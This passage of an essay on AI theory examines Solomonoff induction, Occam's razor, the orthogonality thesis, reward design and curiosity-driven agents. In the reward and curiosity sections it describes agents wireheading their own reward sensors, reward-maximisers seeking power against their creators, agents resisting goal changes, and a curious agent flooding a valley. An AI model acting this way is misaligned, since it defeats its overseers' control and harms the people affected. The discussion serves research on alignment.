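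It is easy to construct a sequence that defeats Laplace's rule from the previous section. The rule sets the probability of a 1 to the number of ones so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. At each step we write the bit with the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The rule starts at 1/2, so we write 0. It then gives 1/3, so we write 1, then 2/4, so we write 0, and then 2/5, so we write 1. The result is 010101…, a very simple pattern. After a thousand bits, Laplace's rule has lost more than 1,000 bits, while the universal forecaster has lost at most 15, given the program length assumed earlier.

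We could repair Laplace's rule by mixing it equally with "repeat 01". The mixture quickly learns the alternation, and on any other sequence it loses at most 1 bit more than Laplace's rule. But it is still computable, so the same three steps produce a new sequence that defeats it. A second repair would lead to a third sequence in the same way.

The sequence that defeats a large forecasting system depends on that system's own output, so a natural process like rainfall is unlikely to follow it. But an opponent with a copy of the system could easily generate it using the system's code and a few extra instructions.

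### The move to semimeasures

Solomonoff noted in 1964 that a mixture of all computable probability measures is not itself computable. Sterkenburg presents Levin's later framework as an attempt to avoid the diagonal argument with a method that works elsewhere in the theory of computation.

Suppose a program could list every computable function that gives an answer for every whole number, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. We could then define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. This function is also computable and always gives an answer, but it differs from each fₙ at n, so it is missing from the list. No program can therefore produce a complete list of these functions. The argument fails if the list may include functions that run forever on some inputs. If g is f₇, for example, then f₇(7) never finishes, and there is no contradiction. A program can list all the functions in this wider class.

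Levin's semimeasures, which allow for programs that stop producing output, are the equivalent for probabilities, and the universal distribution M is one of them. M therefore seems to meet a relaxed version of both of Putnam's conditions, since it dominates every member of a class it belongs to and a program can approximate it from below.

But this describes the probability of a whole sequence, while a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, M(x1) / M(x). Raising the estimate of the denominator lowers the ratio. The invented numbers below show what can happen as a program runs for longer.

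| Running time | Estimate of M(x1) | Estimate of M(x) | Forecast that 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2/16 | 4/16 | 50% |
| One day | 2/16 | 8/16 | 25% |
| One year | 6/16 | 8/16 | 75% |

Both estimates only ever rise, but the forecast drops and then climbs. Someone watching it cannot tell whether it will change again, or in which direction. Computer scientists call such a quantity limit-computable. A program's estimates eventually converge to the right value, but no one can tell at any point how close they are.

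Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approximate the universal forecaster's forecasts from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof, also by a diagonal argument. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a sequence. We write 1s until the program's estimate for another 1 exceeds 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The estimate always exceeds 1/2 eventually, because the universal forecaster learns every computable sequence, including one that continues with only 1s. Since the estimates never fall, the true forecast also exceeds 1/2 at that point. The forecaster therefore favors a 1 just before each of infinitely many 0s, so it never learns the sequence. But the sequence is computable, so the forecaster would have to learn it, and this contradiction shows that the program cannot exist.

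A supporter might then accept limit-computable forecasters as legitimate methods. But M would need to match all of them, and a version of Putnam's argument rules out a best forecaster in that class too. In practice, anyone who uses M also has to stop the calculation at some point and act on the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole method is computable, and there is a sequence it fails to predict. If no program could make that decision, nobody could carry out the method.

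Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well say M fails both of Putnam's conditions as call it the best compromise between them. He concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

### Neth's dilemma

Supporters of Solomonoff induction have standard answers to its two best-known objections. The first objection is that the forecasts depend on the reference machine. Supporters reply that any two universal priors dominate each other, so by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, their forecasts converge with probability 1 as the data accumulate. The second objection is that no program can compute the forecasts. Supporters answer that a real system could approximate them, for instance by limiting how long each candidate program may run.

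Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the two answers are incompatible. Any approximation that a machine can run is computable, so by Putnam's argument it assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then doesn't ensure that the two will converge, because it applies only to priors that agree on which events have probability zero.

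Laplace's rule and its repaired version can disagree more and more, even on the same data. After 01 repeated ten times, the repaired version gives a probability of more than 99.9999% that the alternation will continue forever. Laplace's rule gives this a probability of zero, and still gives the next bit even odds. Further alternation pushes the first figure even closer to 100% and leaves the second at zero. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have proved more generally that if one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give a positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement.

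Supporters could insist that all acceptable approximations rule out the same sequences. These approximations would then all assume that certain computable patterns never occur, which is the sort of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid. Supporters could also say that their real prior is the incomputable one and that they use the approximation only to estimate it. Neth accepts that this would work if anyone could hold such a prior, but he doubts that a person or a machine can, since a physical agent can probably represent and act on only computable probabilities.

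The dilemma counts against the claim that M is both objective and usable. An AI system would need M to be both if it were to work without human assumptions. The dilemma doesn't affect M as a mathematical object, and it isn't a problem for subjective Bayesians, who never expected people to agree without shared assumptions.

### What simplicity adds

Computability aside, the ideal forecaster's preference for short programs may not be the reason it succeeds. That preference came from feeding fair coin tosses to a universal machine. If the coin instead landed on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of fifteen 1s would have a weight of 0.9^15, or about 0.21, while a program of five 0s would have a weight of 0.1^5, or 0.00001. The longer program would outweigh the shorter one by about 20,000 to 1.

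We might expect the biased coin to produce a different family of priors, but it doesn't. According to the representation theorem, which Sterkenburg proved in a general form in 2017, the following three sets are identical:

- the priors that come from running universal machines on fair coin tosses
- the priors that come from running them on any other computable random source, provided that the source gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability
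- the weighted mixtures of all Levin's semimeasures, with any computable positive weights.

(The second set leaves out some machines for technical reasons.) The weights in the third set need not depend on program length. For example, item *i* on a standard list could get weight 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. So any universal prior that can be described as a preference for short programs can also be described without mentioning length.

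Sterkenburg concludes from this that nobody has shown simplicity helps make the forecasts accurate. The proof that they become accurate uses only dominance, a property that does not depend on how we describe the prior. He also points out that any forecaster corresponds to some code in which the sequences it expects have short descriptions, so the advice to prefer simplicity is empty until someone chooses the code.

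Supporters can answer with the last argument in their case for objectivity, that no computable rival improves on the simplicity weights by much more than the length of its own program. This is a real advantage over a list that happens to put the true theory in billionth place. But it is also a form of dominance, because it means that the simplicity weights give each hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any computable rival gives it. That fraction also depends on the reference machine.

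### The ideal as a "gold standard"

Solomonoff thought his theory was useful even though it is incomputable, and in 1997 he suggested that it could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Perfect consistency is a similar ideal, worth aiming for even though nobody's beliefs achieve it. An engineer who has picked a reference machine can approach Solomonoff's ideal by letting each candidate program run for a second, then a minute, then an hour. On this account, machine learning might be slowly approaching Solomonoff induction through increases in computing power.

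Sterkenburg finds that description uninformative. For any computable method, someone could design a universal machine on which that method is the only program that finishes within the time limit. The method would then count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, so the description would fit any computable methods the field had produced. Researchers also can't use the gold standard to decide which of the infinitely many universal priors to approximate, or to predict which of two approximations will do better over the next year. Every approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg thinks the ideal offers little practical advice beyond including as many hypotheses as possible, and that designers would do better to study the biases their methods actually have.

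His objection is strongest before a machine has been chosen. Once the machine is fixed, the average extra loss that Li and Teng studied does rank approximations from better to worse, although an approximation with a good average can still fail badly in particular worlds. But choosing the machine is one of the design decisions that the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Occam's razor without a simple world

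Much of the appeal of a simplicity prior comes from the belief that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for that belief. They observe that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, such as particles and galaxies or cells and mammals. They would rather scientists report what follows from each plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence than choose one for its simplicity.

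However, Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends Occam's razor without that belief, using the standard mathematical theory of machine learning. A learner has to sort items into two groups, such as pictures with and without a cat. Before any data arrive, someone chooses a class of possible rules. The learner then receives labeled examples and picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on them. If the class is too rich, it will contain some rule that fits the examples by luck and fails on new ones.

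The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. If each rule is a straight line dividing a plane in two, the rules can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways. They cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension is 3. The class of all polynomial curves can label any number of points in every way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

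The theory's central theorem is that a learner can be confident of getting close to the best rule in the class, whatever process generates the data, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The number of examples it needs grows roughly in line with

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d is the VC dimension, ε is the acceptable gap between the chosen rule and the best one, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing that target. A class with ten times the dimension needs up to ten times as many examples, and halving the gap takes four times as many. Sterkenburg's argument is about means and ends. Anyone who wants this guarantee has to keep the class simple, and that is so whether or not the truth is simple.

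Unlike Solomonoff's measure of simplicity, VC dimension applies to a class of rules rather than to a single rule, so a small class of extremely complicated rules counts as simple. The class of all sine waves counts as complex because its VC dimension is infinite, even though it has only one adjustable number. The guarantee also compares the learner only with the best rule in the class, which may be a poor one. A designer therefore needs prior knowledge to judge how far to simplify the class.

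Designers often know too little to commit to one small class. Sterkenburg's sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), considers methods that search a series of classes, from simple to rich, and add a penalty for richness to the count of mistakes. Suppose there are 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule is already in the 25th class, the guaranteed gap is just over half what it would be if the learner searched the largest class without a penalty. If the best rule appears only in the 100th class, the guaranteed gap is about 2% larger than it would be without the penalty. A designer whose series suits the problem badly will probably be able to tell, because the chosen rule will either make many mistakes on the examples or come from one of the richest classes. She can then start again with a different series.

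The philosopher John Norton considers arguments of this type circular. He thinks appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the subject, and that an ordering from simple to complex helps only if it matches those facts. Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues lend him some support, since they derived better bounds for the penalty when the true rule is in the simpler class and worse ones when it is not. Sterkenburg agrees that the guarantees are stronger when the ordering suits the subject. But he thinks a designer can sensibly use the penalty without being sure that it does, and he quotes Grünwald's remark that a strategy is "clever" or "stupid" rather than true or false.

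Sterkenburg seems to have the stronger argument in the narrow dispute, since a bet can be reasonable without a belief that it will pay off. But the learner he defends still depends on assumptions. The examples must come independently from one stable source, and somebody must choose and order the classes before seeing the examples, a choice on which the theory gives no guidance. Sterkenburg also leaves open how far the argument extends to deep learning, where very rich classes often generalize well without an explicit penalty.

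## The view that judging outcomes needs values no predictive prior contains

Suppose the critics in the previous section are wrong, and someone builds a machine with a perfect universal prior. It forecasts rivers, markets and conversations as well as anything could. People who hold the third view think this machine would still have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Their argument has three steps:

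1. A predictive prior scores a hypothesis by its length, and Bayes' rule adjusts the score by how well the hypothesis fits the data. Neither depends on whether the hypothesis describes a good world.
2. Two agents can therefore have the same prior, the same data and the same forecasts, and still want opposite things, like the town that dreads a flood and the farmer who wants its silt.
3. Since the same forecasts are compatible with every ranking of outcomes, they do not determine one.

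Someone could object to the second step by arguing that forecasts already contain values. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that a hungry agent might assign higher probability to outcomes in which it gets food, so its beliefs would reveal its goal. The paper defines an agent's "epistemic utility" as the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred.

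This score is the log loss from earlier with the sign reversed, and it ranks forecasts rather than outcomes. If food arrives on 30% of days, a forecaster who always says 30% has an average log loss of 0.88 bits a day, while a hungry forecaster who always says 60% has 1.15. Training on the score therefore removes the wishful thinking that was supposed to reveal the goal. If we used the same logarithm to rank outcomes, the agent would prefer whatever it considered most likely, including hunger during a famine.

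### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

The argument goes back at least to 1740, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals describe how things are and then, without warning, begin to say how they ought to be. He thought "ought" expressed a new relation, and he could not see how anyone could deduce it from premises that lacked it. Philosophers now call this the is–ought gap.

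Hume argued that however closely we examine an act such as wilful murder, we find only passions, motives, intentions and thoughts. We find the vice only when we look inward and notice our own disapproval. A universal forecaster could predict the murder, the trial and even the witnesses' horror, since that horror is one more fact about the world, but nothing in those predictions would make the forecaster horrified too.

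Hume also made a separate argument about motivation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* presents it, moral distinctions can influence what people do but reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone. Solomonoff induction is close to a mathematical definition of reason alone in this sense, because it only finds patterns and updates on evidence. If Hume was right, something else has to turn its conclusions into a choice.

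### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a similar claim about artificial agents. His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of π forever. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

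Hume's theory of motivation gives the thesis some support, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner.

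The thesis would be far harder to defend if intelligence were defined to include an understanding of what is worth wanting, as some moral realists would prefer. It is also a thesis about which agents are possible, so it doesn't predict which goals a particular training method will produce. But possibility is enough for an argument about priors, because if an excellent forecaster could have either of two opposite goals, its forecasting skill doesn't determine which one it has.

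### Who controls the reward

AIXI gets its goal from outside its prior, even though it starts with no particular goal and learns what earns reward. Each percept it receives includes a reward. Some programs in its prior give reward when the valley is dry, and others give reward when the valley floods. AIXI rules out the programs that don't match the rewards it receives, so whoever sends those rewards sets its goal.

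Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, describe exactly what happens when the signs change. They allow rewards from −1 to 1, where a negative reward is a punishment. Every environment μ has a twin μ̄ that behaves identically except that each reward has the opposite sign. Every agent π likewise has a twin π̄, which acts as π would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. Writing V for the expected total reward, they prove that

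V(π̄ in μ̄) = −V(π in μ)

If π collects 0.6 in some environment, its equally capable twin takes the same actions in the reversed environment and collects −0.6.

The person who sets the goal may be a judge. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 from a judge for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A moderately intelligent program will try to win. A more intelligent one may learn to alter its own sensor to report 1 whatever happens on the board, which researchers call wireheading. Whoever controls the channel still sets the goal, but the agent now controls the channel.

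As a remedy, Everitt and Hutter treat the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent has two sets of beliefs. One predicts the reward it will observe, and the other, built from a prior C(u) over utility functions, predicts the reward an honest judge would give. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree. A program that has no information about which positions count as wins might assign a probability of 1/3 to an honest judge sending 1. It would also assign a probability of 1 to a rewired sensor reporting 1. Since these probabilities differ, the program may not rewire the sensor.

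This removes the incentive to cheat but requires more human input, because the designer has to supply the prior C(u) and the judge still has to supply rewards. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify C(u) robustly.

### One set of beliefs, any utility function

It is also possible to remove the reward channel altogether. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, leave AIXI's beliefs as they are and replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u that scores whole histories of actions and percepts. The agent then follows the policy

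π* = argmax_π E[ u(history) | π, ξ ]

where ξ is the usual mixture of computable environments, weighted by 2^(−K). The environments no longer need to produce rewards at all. One reason for the change is safety. Wyeth and Hutter think that an AIXI built to maximise reward would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. They would like a goal that users can specify separately from the rest of the agent.

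An optimal policy provably exists whenever the utility function u is continuous, meaning that any two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. A discounted sum of rewards is one example. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first hundred steps can change the total by less than 0.0003.

An example from their paper shows why the continuity condition matters. An agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. The reward is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best. The utility function is not continuous because the history in which the agent never presses the button is worth 0, even though its first million steps are identical to those of a history worth almost 1.

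Continuity rules this out by making the distant future matter less and less. For any margin of error, nothing that happens after a certain number of steps can change the utility by more than that margin. Only finitely many plans cover those steps, so one of them is best to within the margin. As the margin shrinks, the plans get longer, and compactness guarantees that some sequence of them converges to a single policy, which is optimal.

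The proof does not depend on what u rewards. Wyeth and Hutter require utilities to be non-negative, so the opposite of u is c − u, where c is a number at least as large as any value of u. This function is continuous whenever u is, and it also has an optimal policy, which is the worst possible policy for u. The mixture ξ is the same for both utilities.

The agent's beliefs don't even determine how to value a history that breaks off, which happens when a hypothesis stops producing output. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a designer has to decide what such a history is worth. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions at every step, and successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first action always gives a reward of 1, for a weighted total of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the agent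 receives it.

If ending means death and no further reward, always choosing the second action has an expected total of 2/3, so the agent should choose the first. If ending means only that the hypothesis has stopped making predictions, a cautious agent could assume that it keeps receiving the smallest possible reward, 1. Always choosing the second action then has an expected total of 4/3, so the agent should do that. The two agents make the same forecasts but choose differently. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that when a hypothesis stops making predictions, the agent has usually died.

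### A simplicity prior over goals

An obvious fix is to use the universal prior for values as well. Each computable utility function U would get a weight of 2^(−K(U)), and the agent would maximise the weighted average without needing rewards or a judge.

But any program for U becomes a program for −U if we add an instruction to reverse the sign of the result. If that instruction takes c bits, the complexities of U and −U differ by at most c, and their weights differ by a factor of at most 2^c. In the average, the pair contributes

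(2^(−K(U)) − 2^(−K(−U))) · U(outcome)

to each outcome. When the two complexities are equal, this is zero.

A simplified example with invented program lengths shows what a predictive prior may leave out. A valley can end up dry or flooded, and there are only two candidate goals. One gives a dry valley +1 and a flooded valley −1, and the other does the reverse.

| Reference machine | Length of "dry is good" | Length of "flood is good" | Expected utility of dry | Expected utility of flood |
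|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | 23 bits | +0.78 | −0.78 |
| B | 21 bits | 21 bits | 0 | 0 |
| C | 23 bits | 20 bits | −0.78 | +0.78 |

On machine A, reversing the sign takes three extra bits, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of "dry is good" and the average for a dry valley is 8/9 − 1/9 = 7/9. The two programs are far from cancelling out, even though they are almost the same length. But the remaining preference comes from the choice of machine. Machine C happens to treat flooding as the basic case, so an agent using it would open the floodgates.

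Machine B follows a construction that Alexander and Hutter devised for environments. Every program begins with a one-bit keyword, POS or NEG. POS runs the rest of the program as usual, and NEG runs it with the rewards reversed. Each environment therefore has the same complexity as its twin with reversed rewards. Alexander and Hutter prove that on such a machine, any agent that ignores its rewards has a Legg–Hutter score of exactly 0, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the twin. If the complexities are unequal, the score can have either sign. For example, one could choose a machine whose simplest environment gives every agent a reward of 1 whatever it does, and then every agent would score above zero.

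Alexander and Hutter consider the symmetric machine the unbiased one because treating high numbers as good is only a convention. If they are right, a simplicity prior over goals is unbiased only when it yields no preference at all.

Forecasts also depend on the choice of machine, but data often soon outweigh the difference, as supporters of Solomonoff induction might point out. River readings cannot do the same for "dry is good" and "flood is good". Both give every reading the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 8 to 1 however many readings the learner collects. The learner needs a further assumption that connects what it observes to what is good. Everitt and Hutter assume that an honest reward equals the true utility of the state, so a single reward of 1 in a dry valley eliminates "flood is good". Their assumption is normative, meaning that it is about values and observation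 alone cannot supply it.

### What an agent can do before it knows its goal

An agent that doesn't know its goal may still have good reasons to act in certain ways. Suppose it operates a sluice gate above the valley. It can flood the valley now, drain the water away now, or hold the water until someone tells it which outcome is good. On machine B, flooding and draining both have an expected utility of 0. If it waits, it will be able to choose the better outcome under either goal, for a utility of 1. The gain from learning first is

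E[ best utility after learning ] − best expected utility now = 1 − 0 = 1

On machine A, the gain from waiting is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22, so the agent should still wait unless it loses more than that by waiting. Whichever goal turns out to be right, the agent should keep the gate working for now.

The formula comes from decision theory. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, provided, among other conditions, that the agent's acts don't change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. London and Mohseni (2025) recount this result in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* and prove a similar one for reflection on one's own values.

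In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. The arborist turns out to care about the seeds and the baker about the rind, so they can divide it in a way that suits both. The arborist might at first value half an orange at 5 (the numbers here are invented). On reflection, she values a half with the seeds at 9 and a half without them at 1. If she were equally likely to get either half, her average would still be 5, but she can now ask for the half worth 9.

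The theorem assumes that the value an agent now assigns to an option equals the value it expects, on average, to assign after reflection. It therefore applies only to agents that already value something, and cannot explain where their first values come from. Waiting also gains the gate operator nothing if nobody will ever tell it the goal, because its beliefs about the goal will not change.

Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for a broader pattern, in which agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Genewein and colleagues add energy, computing hardware and time to the list. A universal prior can help an agent work out that these things are useful, but they are useful for almost any purpose, so knowing this doesn't help the agent choose one. An agent that is unsure of its goal, like the gate operator,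 has a reason to listen to people who would change it, whereas Bostrom says an agent with a settled goal has a reason to stop them.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

Game-playing systems are the clearest practical case of learning without human examples. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying human games. It started with a randomly set neural network and played against itself, using the network at each move to search through possible continuations. After each game, the program labelled the positions with the final result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to predict that result and the moves the search had favored. Within hours or days, depending on the game, AlphaZero was beating the strongest existing programs.

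People gave AlphaZero the rules, including the rule that checkmate wins. MuZero, which followed in 2019, planned with a model it had learned from experience instead of a simulator that followed the rules. It also learned dozens of Atari video games from the images on the screen. But the result of each board game and the score in each video game still came from outside the system.

Suppose the chess program's designers had given a reward of 1 to the player whose king was checkmated. With the same board, moves and learning method, training would have produced a player that tried to get its own king checkmated. Millions of games of self-play would not have revealed a mistake, because that reward would have been the program's only standard for judging outcomes.

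MuZero also shows that a goal can influence what a system learns about the world. Its designers trained the model to predict rewards, future results and good moves, rather than to reproduce the whole board or screen, so it could omit any detail that made no difference to these predictions. It might omit a decorative cloud in a video game, for example, whereas a universal forecaster would have to predict the cloud's every pixel. In systems like this one, the goal people choose partly determines what the world model contains as well as how the system uses it.

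### How complex human values are

Winning at chess can be defined in one line, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values have no comparably short definition. People care about pleasure, friendship, fairness, discovery, variety and much else, and how they trade these off depends on the situation. A goal that left out only the wish for variety might be best satisfied by one excellent experience, repeated forever. If Yudkowsky is right, a simplicity prior over goals is worse than uninformative, because it favors the wrong ones. Suppose that human values take a million bits to write down and "calculate digits of π" takes a thousand. The prior then favors calculating digits of π over human values by 2^999,000 to 1. Bostrom likewise expects it to be easier to build an AI with a goal like counting grains of sand than one with human-like values.

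Even a very long list of scores might not be enough. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a single utility function loses the hierarchical structure of our values, because it records how much we value an outcome but not why. Two people may give a new road the same score, one because ambulances will use it to reach the hospital and the other because he likes driving. If the hospital closes, only the first has a reason to change her mind, and we could not learn that from the scores alone.

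Perhaps the best objection to Yudkowsky is that complex values could have a simple source, as the digits of π do. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* itself describes a standard account in which people, like other learning agents, have a basic capacity to evaluate experiences as positive or negative. If this capacity is fairly simple and people learn the rest of their values from experience, then most of the million bits would describe human lives rather than the capacity. A system that already had a detailed model of those lives might need only a short extra instruction, such as "do what these people would approve of".

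This could make human values much easier to describe, and it is a serious reply to the claim about complexity. It helps less if the system has no human input. The model of people's lives would have to come from data about them, and inferring their preferences from their behavior has its own difficulties, which a later section describes. The prior would also not favor that instruction over its rivals. "Do what these people would hate" needs the same model of the same people, and on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machine the descriptions of the two goals are exactly the same length.

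## The view that goals could come from learning itself or from reasoning

A simplicity prior over goals gives opposite goals nearly equal weight, but an agent might not need a list of candidate goals. Some researchers have defined an agent's goal in terms of learning, so that it prefers whatever will teach it most. Some philosophers hold that there are facts about what is good and that a capable enough reasoner would find them. In either case, nobody would have to tell the agent which outcomes to prefer.

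### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that keeps a record of everything it observes, along with a program, the compressor, that reproduces the record from as few bits as possible. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives the number of bits saved as a reward:

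r(t+1) = C(p_t, h) − C(p_(t+1), h)

Here h is the record up to step t+1, p_t is the old compressor, p_(t+1) is the new one, and C is the number of bits each compressor needs to reproduce h. The formula compares the two compressors on the same record, so the agent is not penalized for having seen more.

Suppose an agent watches a lighthouse for 1,000 seconds and stores one bit per second, 1 for light and 0 for dark. It then notices that the light alternates every second. If the rule and the length of the record take 40 bits to store, the agent's reward is the 960 bits it saves. Another 1,000 seconds of the same light bring almost no reward, because the compressor already has the rule, so the agent does better to look elsewhere.

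Pure noise gives the agent no reward, because a record of coin tosses can almost never be compressed. A dark room soon stops giving reward, because its record shrinks to a few bits almost at once and then cannot shrink further. Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded the agent for prediction errors. He changed the rule in 1991 because such an agent will settle wherever noise or its own limitations keep its errors high.

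Schmidhuber develops a theory of taste from this formula. An observer finds something beautiful if it has a short description given what she already knows, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. She tires of a song she has heard ten times in a row, dislikes one whose rhythm seems random to her, and enjoys one with a pattern she is beginning to catch. Schmidhuber views physics the same way. Newton's law of gravity greatly shortened the description of falling apples and other objects, and Einstein's theory shortened it again. If Schmidhuber is right, a rule defined only in terms of bits explains much of what people value in music, mathematics and jokes.

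He doesn't claim that it explains everything. A hot bath on a cold day provides what he calls external reward, which comes from outside the learning process, and the agent's total reward can be the sum of the two kinds. He also assumes from the start that compression is good, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity might harm the agent. His main practical argument treats curiosity as a means to other goals. He argues that an agent with limited computing power and rare rewards would take too long to discover that curiosity helps it get them, so its designers should build curiosity in.

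### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau took the idea further by making knowledge the agent's only goal. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes a "completely autonomous agent that does not require a teacher", halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. It plans as AIXI does, but it has no reward channel. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out two versions. The entropy-seeking agent maximises its expected surprise:

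V_Ent(π) = E[ −log₂ ξ(percepts | actions) | π ]

The information-seeking agent maximises what it expects to learn about which environment it is in:

V_IG(π) = Σ_i w(ν_i) · KL(ν_i, ξ | π)

In both formulas, ξ is the mixture of environments, given everything the agent has seen so far. The agent plans up to a fixed horizon. The weight w(ν_i) is the current probability of environment ν_i. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra log loss from forecasting with the mixture when ν_i is the true environment. The weighted sum equals the expected drop in the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

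For example, an agent in a room can look at a lamp that is always on, a screen that shows one of four colours at random, or a card in a closed box. It knows how the lamp and the screen work. The card is red or blue, with equal probability.

| Looks at | Surprise, first look | Surprise, each later look | Information, first look | Information, each later look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
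| Screen | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Card | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

With ten looks, the entropy-seeking agent can collect 20 bits by watching only the screen, but 19 if it spends one look on the card, so it never opens the box. The information-seeking agent opens the box because seeing the card gives a divergence of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Each of the two possible environments assigns probability 1 to the colour its card has, while the mixture assigns 1/2. For the screen, the environments and the mixture always assign the same probabilities, so the divergence is 0.

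In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. The agent works properly only in worlds without chance, where the two formulas coincide. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) present the information-seeking version in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* and show that it does not treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could never leave.

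Seeking surprise can also mislead an agent when its probabilities sum to less than 1, as they can under Solomonoff's prior. Leike gives an example with two possible worlds and two actions. The first action returns a symbol that identifies the world 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. The second returns a symbol half the time and nothing otherwise, but the symbol is the same in both worlds. The expected surprise is 0.43 bits for the first action and 0.5 bits for the second, so an entropy-seeking agent chooses the second, even though it learns nothing about which world it is in.

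One clear advantage of knowledge over reward as a goal is that a knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from wireheading, which ruined the chess program in the previous section. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent, each with access to a box that lets it control its own inputs. The box undermined the agents that sought reward, a set goal or correct predictions, but the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as intended. Orseau explained to Muehlhauser that an agent cannot fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own inputs.

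The information-seeking agent is probably the best counterexample to the view that a predictive prior cannot produce a ranking of outcomes. Apart from the horizon, everything in V_IG comes from the prior and the data. No one sends the agent rewards or specifies which outcomes are better.

However, someone decided that the agent should maximise V_IG. An agent that minimises V_IG needs the same prior and would shut itself in the dark room. Wyeth and Hutter treat knowledge-seeking as one of many utility functions that their generalised AIXI could have. The human input is considerably reduced, to a single design choice, but that choice still determines what the agent tries to do.

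There is also no clear reason why the resulting ranking would be good for anyone. Suppose the agent operates a sluice gate above a valley. If it keeps the gate closed, it can predict the day almost perfectly and expects to learn 0.1 bits. If it opens the gate, the valley floods and the agent learns which of 32 equally likely places in the flood bank gives way first, which is 5 bits. It therefore opens the gate, because its ranking counts only expected information and not harm to the people in the valley.

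The goal can also run out. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely environments can expect to gain at most 10 bits in its whole life. Once it has them, it is indifferent between all possible futures. (With infinitely many environments and no end date, Leike notes, the expected total may not even be finite unless the agent discounts the future or has a suitable prior.)

A defender could reply that knowledge helps with almost any goal, so other people would benefit from what the agent learned. They might, if the experiments did not kill them and they could use the results. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed and Leike describes, uses knowledge more safely, to serve a goal that does not come from its curiosity. It explores while the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and otherwise pursues reward as AIXI does.

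### Curiosity in video games

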